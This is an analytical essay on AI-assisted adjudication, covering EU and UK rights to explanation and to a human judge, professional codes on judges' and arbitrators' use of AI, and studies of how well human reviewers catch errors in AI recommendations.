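European law now entitles people to more information about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that her right under EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" required Dun & Bradstreet to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't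 be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" make this a right to a causal explanation. A credit company can comply by changing the income figure for a customer and recalculating the score. An office that relies on a language model could run a similar test, but given the results of Young and Mehta's experiments, it can't honestly comply by asking the model to explain its output.

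The right mainly covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement, so most AI-assisted judgments fall outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant to courts. It entitles a person to an explanation from whoever used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk systems include tools that help courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar tools in out-of-court dispute resolution. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a court that uses such a system will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

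That right covers more decisions than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet* but requires a less detailed explanation. It includes decisions that a person made with AI's help, but a court could probably satisfy it by explaining that a tool drafted the background section and the judge edited it, without finding out what had shaped the draft. The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, and a court may argue that this exemption covers summarisers, although a summary can influence everything that follows.

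None of these rights helps people who don't know that AI was involved. A litigant who doesn't know that software summarised her evidence can't ask whether it left something out. Official guidance in England reminds judges that they don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. This has some merit, since judges don't list what their clerks did, and a judge who admits to using AI may attract a challenge that a less honest colleague avoids. But parties have known about clerks for centuries, and they may not know that a judge used AI.

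A short statement of what the tool did seems a fair compromise. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, gave one in 2025 in a dispute about which documents a party had to hand over. He wrote that he had used AI to summarise the papers but not for legal research, and that he had checked the summaries. He added that the case suited this approach because he didn't have to assess anyone's honesty. These details gave the parties something to check, unlike a bare statement that AI had assisted with the decision.

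### The same ruling, written twice

Suppose the judge in the café case decides for the owner. A language model could produce this in seconds:

> The court has carefully considered all the evidence and submissions. The duty to repair within a reasonable time must reflect commercial realities and the legitimate expectations of both parties. Having weighed the totality of the circumstances, the court prefers the owner's account and concludes that eleven weeks was unreasonable. The manufacturer must refund €9,000.

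The paragraph reads well and could be right. But if you replace "owner's" with "manufacturer's", "unreasonable" with "reasonable" and the refund with a dismissal, the rest of it supports the opposite result equally well. The manufacturer can't tell whether the judge considered its argument about the wiring, and an appeal court would have nothing to examine.

The second version reaches the same result on the refund:

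> (1) The roaster failed because of a faulty heating element. The engineer found a cracked weld (report, page 6). The manufacturer blames the café's wiring, but the engineer measured the supply and found it within the limits in the manual (page 9). (2) The manufacturer's technician says the owner admitted to him that she had not followed the manual. She denies it. His note from that day does not mention an admission (exhibit 12), but he may not have written everything down. I cannot tell who is right, but it makes no difference, because the engineer says that misuse could not have cracked the weld (page 7). (3) Eleven weeks was not a reasonable time. The manufacturer waited three weeks for the part, and its technician was then ill for four (exhibits 14 and 15). I accept both explanations. The manufacturer has not explained the other four weeks, and it knew that the café could not supply its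 customers without the roaster (exhibit 3). (4) Clause 9 of the contract allows a refund if a repair is late, so the manufacturer must pay €9,000. (5) The owner also claims for two lost wholesale customers. One wrote that he was leaving because of the delay (exhibit 18). The other had complained about prices before the roaster failed (exhibit 20), so I am not satisfied that she left because of the delay. I award €1,400 for the first customer and nothing for the second. (6) I used a language model to put the messages in date order and, after I had reached my decision, to draft points 1 and 3. I checked each reference against the exhibits and removed a sentence from the draft that wrongly described the technician's note as recording an admission.

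Karp and colleagues designed their Polish system in a similar way. Each draft had to identify the legal basis, show how the facts met or failed each of its conditions, and discuss both sides' positions, using only provisions and facts the system had already extracted. They chose this structure to reduce invented law, but it also helps the losing party. The manufacturer can look at exhibit 15 and argue that the technician was ill for eight weeks instead of four, and if that is true, the reasoning in paragraph 3 fails.

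Paragraph 2 may be the hardest to get from a model asked for a persuasive judgment, because in it the judge admits that she doesn't know whom to believe. Her admission also protects the result, since an appeal court that trusted the technician more than she did would still have no reason to reverse her.

The numbered version doesn't prove how the judge decided. She may have favored the owner within the first five minutes and found the exhibits later, and a good model could have written all of it, including the paragraph about its own mistake. The chat log could show whether the model made that mistake, and the manufacturer's lawyer can check everything else in the six paragraphs against the file in perhaps an hour.

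## Legal requirements for a human decision-maker

Suppose a language model wrote all six paragraphs of the café judgment, every reference to the exhibits was correct, and the court issued the judgment without a judge. The manufacturer would have no mistake to appeal against, but it might still object that it was entitled to a human judge.

Lawyers arguing about whether a judge must be human have to rely on texts whose drafters never imagined any other kind. In Europe the main one is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the UK. It gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law".

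### Can a machine be a tribunal?

Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, argues that an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some people disagree. His main reason is the position of courts in a democracy. The government may use AI to set your pension, but a judge is your last chance to challenge the result. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, says people have a fundamental right to have other humans determine final outcomes, at least if they haven't accepted another method in advance.

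He is less sure that the Convention already contains this right, and says in the same speech that this "may be a big assumption". He argues more convincingly that English courts couldn't replace their judges without an Act of Parliament, whatever Article 6 means.

The European Court of Human Rights has given some support to the view that the European Convention on Human Rights requires a human judge. In *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), it held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. A program could be technically competent, but it's hard to see what moral integrity would mean for it. However, the case was about irregular appointments of human judges, and nobody had asked the Court about machines.

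The essay *Why a Human Court?*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argues that a machine could be independent and impartial. Independence means that the government and the parties can't interfere with the decision, and technical safeguards could in principle protect a program from them too. A human judge depends on her education, her culture and the databases she searches, and nobody thinks this makes her dependent in the legal sense, so an AI judge's reliance on its programmers and data, which critics object to, needn't make it dependent either. This seems right. The essay's further claim that a machine is more transparent, because experts can inspect its data, doesn't fit today's commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data.

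The essay still concludes that most cases, except simple matters such as unpaid, undisputed invoices, need a human, because a fair hearing requires the tribunal to examine each side's evidence and arguments properly. Part of this argument rests on the outdated assumption that AI works from closed sets of data and can't handle evidence that nobody predicted. Current models can read an unfamiliar file and discuss how the documents fit together. A stronger point is that courts also restrain governments, and have to judge when a parliament or ministry has failed badly enough for them to step in, though few ordinary disputes, such as a claim about a coffee roaster, raise that question.

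Vos's own estimate that about 15 million civil disputes arise in England and Wales each year supports the best argument against his view. Most people with a £50 dispute will never see a human judge, so a right to one protects them very little. Article 6 also requires a hearing within a reasonable time, and a court can violate that requirement by making people wait years for a human judge.

A state could try to satisfy both demands by letting a machine decide first and giving the loser a full rehearing before a judge. The European Court has allowed something similar for professional disciplinary bodies, which don't have to meet every requirement of Article 6 if a court can reconsider the whole case. It was stricter with an ordinary criminal court in *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), so a new body for small disputes could probably rely on a later rehearing more easily than an existing court could.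 However, many losers wouldn't appeal over £50, so the machine's decision would be final for them.

### Agreeing to a machine

Vos doesn't object to machine-made decisions if both sides agree to them. He expects people to use them first for largely mechanical questions, such as damages for personal injury. He notes that eBay handles about 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention. In the courts, he would require fully informed consent and legislation passed after careful debate. In arbitration, he thinks the parties' agreement is enough.

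European human rights law lets people give up their right to a court by agreeing to arbitrate, but only if they do so freely and unequivocally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein hadn't freely accepted arbitration, because she couldn't compete professionally without it.

Pechstein's case raises a problem for Vos's prediction that litigants will prefer a machine that decides in minutes to a judge who takes months or years. If the café owner will go bankrupt before a judge can hear her, she may accept the machine because the state has made the alternative useless. Her consent would be more convincing if she could get a human hearing within a reasonable time. A state that saves money by letting its courts slow down would therefore find it harder to rely on the consent of people who couldn't wait.

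### The acting judge in Johannesburg

Milo calls a July 2026 South African opinion the common law world's leading judicial discussion of the risks of a judge delegating decisions to AI. It arose from a dispute between divorced parents over the father's wish to move their two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, ruled for the mother. In a later judgment, the acting judge ordered that the children stay at their school while the father sought to appeal. That judgment had about a dozen faulty references, and five of its paragraphs cited *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, a case that doesn't exist.

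In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because nobody had yet heard his side, and she referred the matter to the body that disciplines lawyers.

She added that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a violation of the father's right to a hearing before a court under section 34 of the Constitution. She did not reach that conclusion, so the remark doesn't bind later courts, though they may find it persuasive. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, supports her by citing the Constitution's wording, which provides for the appointment of a suitably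 qualified "woman or man" as a judicial officer, who must take an oath. That is a better textual argument than Vos has, because Article 6 contains no such words.

Opperman dealt with the invented law by deciding the question again from real cases, and the father still lost. India's Supreme Court had taken a much stricter approach earlier that month, in a judgment she quotes, holding that a decision is void if even "an iota" of invented material enters the process, whether or not it affected the result. The Indian rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But in this case it would have sent the parents back to court over a school their children were already attending, even though a judge who had checked the law could settle the matter at once.

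Others soon treated Opperman's suspicion as a finding. allAfrica's *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* reports that in an October 2026 ruling, Sean Snyman, another acting judge, described *FJL v TGO* as a case in which an acting judge "was found to have used AI hallucinations" and said that Opperman had called for "zero tolerance". Opperman made no such finding, and the phrase "zero tolerance" comes from the Indian judgment.

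Even if people have a right to a human judge, they will struggle to enforce it. Webber Wentzel points out that South African courts presume that judges keep their oath, and that the courts protect judges' deliberations from disclosure, so a litigant who suspects that a judge relied on AI has almost no way to prove it. The firm found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose their use of AI. South Africa's judiciary has drafted a policy that would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution from AI and name the tool, but according to ITWeb it was still not final in October 2026.

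A right to proper consideration is easier to enforce. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* describes a South African case in which the chairperson of a disciplinary hearing cited four authorities in a ruling against three municipal employees. Two were invented, and he misrepresented a third. The Labour Court didn't decide whether AI had produced them. Either the chairperson had relied on a tool blindly, or he had made the mistakes himself and failed to correct them when the employees challenged him. The second possibility was at least preliminary evidence that he hadn't applied an independent mind to the law, and the court paused the hearing. The employees therefore didn't need to know whether he had used AI.

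### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates tools according to how risky their use is. Annex III, point 8 classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation and, on the usual reading, arbitration. The Act's preamble limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. ASSIS, the Brazilian assistant that drafts decisions from the case file, would clearly be high-risk if a European court used it.

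Tools for purely ancillary administrative work fall outside the category. The preamble's examples include removing names from judgments and helping staff communicate. Article 6 of the Act also exempts some tools that do fall within a listed use, if they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome. To qualify, a tool has to do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting the café owner's messages in date order
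- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a judgment
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing the exhibits.

The exemption never applies if the tool profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as behaviour. A program that scores Colin's risk of following Ruth again is therefore not exempt, even if it is described as preparatory.

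Annex III classifies only the justice tools it lists as high-risk, though Vos attributes the classification of justice systems to Article 14. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. Article 26 separately requires the system's user, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

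These duties concern what a judge is able to do, so a court could meet all of them even if its judge approved every draft without reading it. The preamble goes further and says that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble only helps to interpret the Act and can't create a ban on its own.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts, now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a European litigant who wants a human decision has to rely on other law.

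### When a recommendation becomes the decision

The most useful law for such a litigant may be Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Someone who consents can still demand that a human intervene, so they give up less than they would by consenting to a machine-made final decision under Vos's proposal.

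Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people. If the café owner trades under her own name, she could invoke it, but a manufacturer that is a company couldn't. The GDPR also applies to courts, though data protection regulators have no power over them when they act as courts.

An organisation could try to avoid the GDPR's restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing (Article 22) by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023) by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A German lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision.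 The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's argument, the customer would have had no effective protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't have known how the score was calculated.

Suppose a court buys a tool that recommends outcomes in small claims, and its judges follow the recommendation in 98 of 100 cases without looking further. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the recommendation could count as the decision, even though a judge signed every order, and the court would then need legislation with proper safeguards to justify the system. It is uncertain whether the ruling extends this far, since it concerned a private contract and the Court of Justice didn't define what it means to draw "strongly" on an automated result. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove reliance, because a careful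 judge who works through each file herself will usually agree with a tool that is usually right.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. One factor is how far the decision rests on profiling. The rules for such decisions are less strict than in the EU. British organisations can generally make them as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

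The *SCHUFA* test depends on how much the output influenced the result, while the British test depends on what the person contributed. A judge who spends an hour on each file but follows the tool every time would probably pass the British test. Under *SCHUFA*, someone could argue that she draws strongly on the tool's output.

Regulators have tried to make "meaningful" more precise. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against token gestures and said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, be able to go against it, and take other factors into account. If "all the relevant data" is read literally, even a senior official who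 reads only an AI summary hasn't carried out a meaningful review.

### What the codes allow

Professional codes address adjudicators more directly. They don't allow an adjudicator to hand over the decision, but they differ on how much of the work leading up to it she can give to AI.

The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024) tells judges that they may not delegate their decision-making authority to anyone, whether a clerk or a computer program. It mostly sets principles for courts that adopt AI, such as security and the ability to explain a tool's output. The *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a London-based professional body, is more detailed. Paragraph 8.2 advises arbitrators not to give AI tasks such as legal research, legal analysis or interpreting the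 facts if this could influence their decisions. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards* (2025) asks for human oversight and accountability but allows much broader use of AI.

| Source | Legal research by AI | Drafting by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Judicial Council | General principles, with no delegation of the decision | The same principles |
| English judicial guidance, October 2025 | Not recommended for finding new law that the judge can't verify | Summaries are acceptable, but chatbots aren't recommended for legal analysis |
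| Opperman in *FJL v TGO* | Acceptable if the judge verifies it | "Drafting support" is acceptable on the same condition |
| Ciarb, paragraph 8.2 | Avoid if it could influence a decision | Avoid if the draft analyses the law or applies it to the facts |
| American Arbitration Association | Acceptable with human oversight | Its AI arbitrator drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it |

Ciarb's advice in paragraph 8.2 makes more sense as a warning about analysis, where an arbitrator may adopt the tool's view before forming her own. Taken literally, it rules out almost all useful research, since an arbitrator looks up the law so that it can influence her decision. Suppose she asks a tool for cases on late repairs, reads the ten it finds and rejects three as irrelevant. This probably weakens her judgment no more than asking a human assistant would. The same guideline also tells arbitrators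 to verify independently any information they get from AI, which suggests that they are allowed to get some.

The American Arbitration Association has built an AI arbitrator that does much of what Ciarb tells arbitrators to avoid. It evaluates the merits of small construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, and drafts the award. Milo explains that the parties first check the AI's summaries of their submissions, a safeguard the Home Office doesn't give asylum claimants. The parties have also chosen this process, whereas Ciarb's guideline has to cover arbitrators whose parties expected them to do the work themselves. The two organisations therefore disagree less than they appear to in the table.

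The guidance for English judges doesn't recommend AI for legal research, but Vos counts "basic legal research" among the things language models do well. The guidance mainly concerns public chatbots, and its warning may not suit the research products connected to legal databases that lawyers and some judges now use.

The codes also differ on whether parties should be told about the use of AI. Under New Zealand's guidance, which Webber Wentzel quotes, judges don't need to disclose their use of a chatbot. Guidelines that a Council of Europe body issued in December 2025 give parties the right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted with. The European approach is more helpful to anyone who wants to rely on the rights described above.

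### How much examination is enough?

Most of these laws and codes require a person to take responsibility for the decision and to have the authority and competence to reach a different one. The data protection regulators also expect the person to have access to all the relevant material, and the fair trial cases add a duty to consider it. None of them specifies how thoroughly the person has to examine the machine's output.

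Snyman's ruling in the Labour Court comes closest, at least for legal research. An arbitrator had relied on a judgment that didn't exist when she let six former Post Office employees pursue their dismissal claims. Snyman held that an arbitrator who uses AI for research must verify that the judgment exists and then "actually read" it to see whether the AI output describes the decision correctly. Anyone can apply this rule and, with access to the arbitrator's notes, check whether she followed it.

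Such a rule is harder to write for facts, because an officer can find out what a summary omits only by reading the whole interview. It is harder still to write one for proposed outcomes, because an observer can't tell whether someone agreed after careful thought or accepted the proposal at once. The European Court's requirement of proper examination doesn't remove this difficulty, because judges mostly show that they have examined a case by writing reasons, and a model can write those too.

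Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area, because the machine produces advice far faster than a judge can check it. If a judge receives 1,000 recommended decisions, he expects economic and time pressure to lead her to approve them. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, whereas one minute each would take just over two working days and save the court far more money. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* adds that judges may feel compelled to follow a system that people regard as superior, particularly judges who face re-election or personal liability for mistakes.

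A legislature could set a minimum time per case, but a judge could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it, and some claims take only a minute to review. It could instead require her to record something she couldn't know without opening the file, such as the exhibit that most strongly supports the losing side. The AI Act, the British test and the codes in the table leave that choice to courts and arbitrators, whose backlogs give them a reason to keep reviews short.

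## How well people catch errors in AI recommendations

A judge who is legally required to review an AI tool's recommendation may still miss its errors. Suppose a tool reports that the café owner sued too late because it mistook the order date for the delivery date. If the judge accepts this without checking the delivery note, which would have shown the error, she has shown automation bias. Psychologists call her mistake a commission error. If the tool instead fails to flag a late claim, and she doesn't check the dates because nothing prompted her to, they call it an omission error.

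She can also make an unjustified rejection by overruling the tool when it correctly reports that the claim is in time, perhaps because it made a mistake last week. This hurts the café owner just as much, but the AI Act doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. A judge who responded to the Act's warning by distrusting everything the tool reported would catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct reports.

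### When review makes the result worse

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The share of decisions that are still wrong after her review is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer misses 50 of them. She also overturns 18 of the 900 that it got right. The final error rate is 6.8 per cent, so her review reduces the number of errors by about a third.

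If the same reviewer uses a better tool that is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, she corrects 10 errors per thousand cases but adds nearly 20, which raises the error rate to about 3 per cent. Her review only helps if the tool is wrong in more than 3.8 per cent of cases. Better models could therefore make her review harmful rather than useful, even if she works as carefully as before.

The formula assumes a yes-or-no answer, where rejecting a wrong output gives the right one. But a judge who sees that a ten-year sentence is too long may still replace it with another wrong number. The formula also counts all errors equally, even though a reviewer who prevents ten wrongful deportations while adding twenty trivial mistakes has done a lot of good. The bigger practical problem is that courts rarely know *e*, *c* or *o*, so researchers have to measure error-catching on tasks where the right answer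 is in the file.

### Thirty thousand unopposed claims

The best study of such a task concerns default judgments, which a court grants because the defendant never responded. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, only 6 per cent of defendants respond, so usually only the court's staff check the claim for mistakes. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, spending an average of four minutes on each to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

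*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The files averaged about 55 pages. At least three trained law students checked each case independently, and the majority view counted as the right answer. In 4 per cent of the cases, the court should have refused judgment outright, for instance because the debt was too old or the company hadn't shown that it owned it. In 10 per cent, the court should have awarded less, and in 32 per cent, the company should have had to correct its paperwork first.

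Four per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the researchers' suggestion that the court may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year is rough. But in a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on these grounds, although six should have been refused. No AI recommendation had misled the staff, and four minutes of human review was not catching the worst defects.

At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, and at ten minutes they would take 5,000. The extra 3,000 hours are less than two full-time employees' work, which doesn't seem like much for the country's largest trial court. Spending the extra time on every kind of case would cost far more, and the number of debt claims is rising.

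### A tool built for checking

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, which is designed to make each recommendation quick to verify. It converts the scanned files into text and splits them by page. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and the language model GPT-4.1 copies out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage on the original page.

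This order of steps largely prevents invented quotes. It also lets the reviewer check the evidence without relying on the model's explanation, which may not be faithful. Earlier experiments found that free-text explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they can check may make them less likely to accept it.

A genuine quote can still mislead a reviewer if the search misses other relevant pages. Suppose page 12 dates the debtor's last payment to 2022, but page 40 dates it to 2018, and the 2018 date would make the claim too old. If the search retrieves only page 12, the reviewer sees a real quote that supports the wrong answer and has little reason to read on. The researchers rarely saw the search miss relevant pages during development, but they used only 20 cases.

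### What the law students caught

To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations. On average, students who saw them judged a requirement correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9 per cent less time.

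The table gives the share of correct answers for each requirement. The middle column shows how the assistant would have done without human review.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
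| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were wrong 11.6 per cent of the time, the AI alone 7.3 per cent and students with the AI 6.3 per cent. The AI accounts for most of the improvement, and the students' review reduced its error rate by only about one-seventh. Yet Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Both results can be true only if the students also rejected some correct recommendations. According to the formula, if they caught half of the errors, they must have overturned nearly 3 per cent of the correct outputs. On the last requirement in the table, students with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

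The students were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers didn't show that this advantage was more than chance. A supporter of machine-made decisions could reasonably ask what the students added.

The researchers also looked for automation bias directly, by counting the times a student accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that students without the AI had judged correctly. They found only a few cases for each requirement, but the cases occurred across requirements, even though students could see the evidence with one click.

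Average accuracy doesn't show how often students caught the errors that matter most to debtors. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have ended the claim. Students alone caught 8 of these, and students with the AI caught 9. For gaps in the chain of ownership, which take more reasoning to spot, each group caught 3 of 6. The AI helped more with claims for too much money. Students with the AI caught 17 of 18, and students alone caught 11.

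Much of the remaining gain came from valid claims. Students working without the AI wrongly rejected many of these, and the AI made students less suspicious. Court staff in Los Angeles hardly ever reject a claim, so they would gain little from being less suspicious.

The experiment differs from court work in other ways. The students were new to the task and followed an explicit checklist, which may improve accuracy by itself. They used the assistant in a single four-hour session, which is too short to show whether people stop checking a tool that is usually right. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could show this.

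The ten-minute limit may matter less than it seems to. Judging from the time savings, students spent nearly six minutes on the seven requirements without the AI and just over four minutes with it. If the website's timer recorded all of their work, the assistant would let the court do this more careful review in about the time it spends now, but it wouldn't shorten the queue.

The most important limit is the kind of question, because every requirement in the table has an answer in the documents, and a person can often confirm an answer faster than she can find it. A judge deciding whether Ruth signed her settlement out of fear cannot confirm the answer by checking a cited passage.

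### Judges who receive a risk score

Judges have more experience than law students, but the recommendations they receive are often harder to check. A criminal risk score, for example, has no linked passage to read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such scores, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. The assessment calculates its scores from nine factors. When judges saw its recommendation, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in deciding who would reoffend didn't differ significantly from those in cases without it.

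Observational studies are slightly more encouraging. A review of 22 studies found that the use of risk scores was associated with small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, judges often departed from a risk assessment tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

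These numbers don't rule out automation bias. A judge who rejects 30 per cent of recommendations may be rejecting the wrong ones. Researchers would need to know how many bad recommendations she accepted, and they can't tell whether a recommendation was bad if she detained the defendant. The trial's null result is also ambiguous. The researchers found that the recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and less accurate than judges deciding alone, so a judge who ignored some of them may have been right to do so.

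Whether overriding an algorithm helps seems to depend on the judge. In a study of 62 judges, a minority outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, facts that the researchers had to collect separately from the case reports. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though having such an address hardly predicts misconduct. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give black defendants longer sentences. A rule that simply lets judges override a tool protects some defendants but exposes others to prejudice that the tool's recommendation might have limited.

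### Numbers that stick

A recommendation can also influence a judge who rejects it. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In a German experiment, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals roll loaded dice to produce a prosecutor's supposed demand and then sentence a shoplifter. People who rolled a nine gave the shoplifter about eight months on average, while those who rolled a three gave about five.

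A calculated recommendation is probably harder for judges to ignore than a roll of dice because it looks respectable. About a tenth of the worksheets used to recommend sentences under Maryland's guidelines contained calculation errors. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used these errors to test the recommendations' influence, and found that the mistakes partly carried over into judges' sentences for drug and violent offences, but not for property offences. They suggest that judges knew property cases well enough not to rely on the worksheet. If so, judges are most likely to catch an AI's mistakes in the cases they know well, where they need its help least.

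Anchoring also makes override rates misleading. If the tool recommends eight years when the right sentence is five, and the judge imposes six and a half, the court's statistics would count this as an override even though she corrected only half of the tool's error.

### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

There is much less evidence about judges who use language models than about judges who use risk scores, an older technology. In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received an assistant called JudgeGPT (unrelated to Ferrari and colleagues' paper of that name) and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. The assistant combined a GPT-4 model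 with a database of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where a fifth of the judges had the assistant and the training, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per resolved case didn't rise.

The size of this effect is a reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 per cent on their own, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, which is a large increase to attribute to a tool they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. The court records also cover only one year after the training began.

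The trial also doesn't show how often judges caught the assistant's errors, because nobody counted those errors. Appeals are a poor measure of this, since a party who doesn't realise that a judgment misstates a precedent won't appeal on that ground. Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. GPT chose the later opinion in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the tool and the training, against 42 per cent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers broadly agreed with its choices, but a clearer opinion can still rest on a mistake that the judge missed.

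In about a fifth of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked the assistant to do something close to the core of their job, such as assess the right decision or write the reasoning without much guidance. Training shifted their use towards editing and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to verify. Training may therefore reduce errors by teaching judges to avoid the tasks on which the model is most likely to fail, without making them better at catching errors.

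### Can human oversight excuse a bad tool?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments rely on human reviewers for protection they can't provide. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works. According to the research he reviews, people defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell which is which. Police in London, for example, overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system threefold. Automation bias also persists when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, so the AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of this bias may do little to prevent it.

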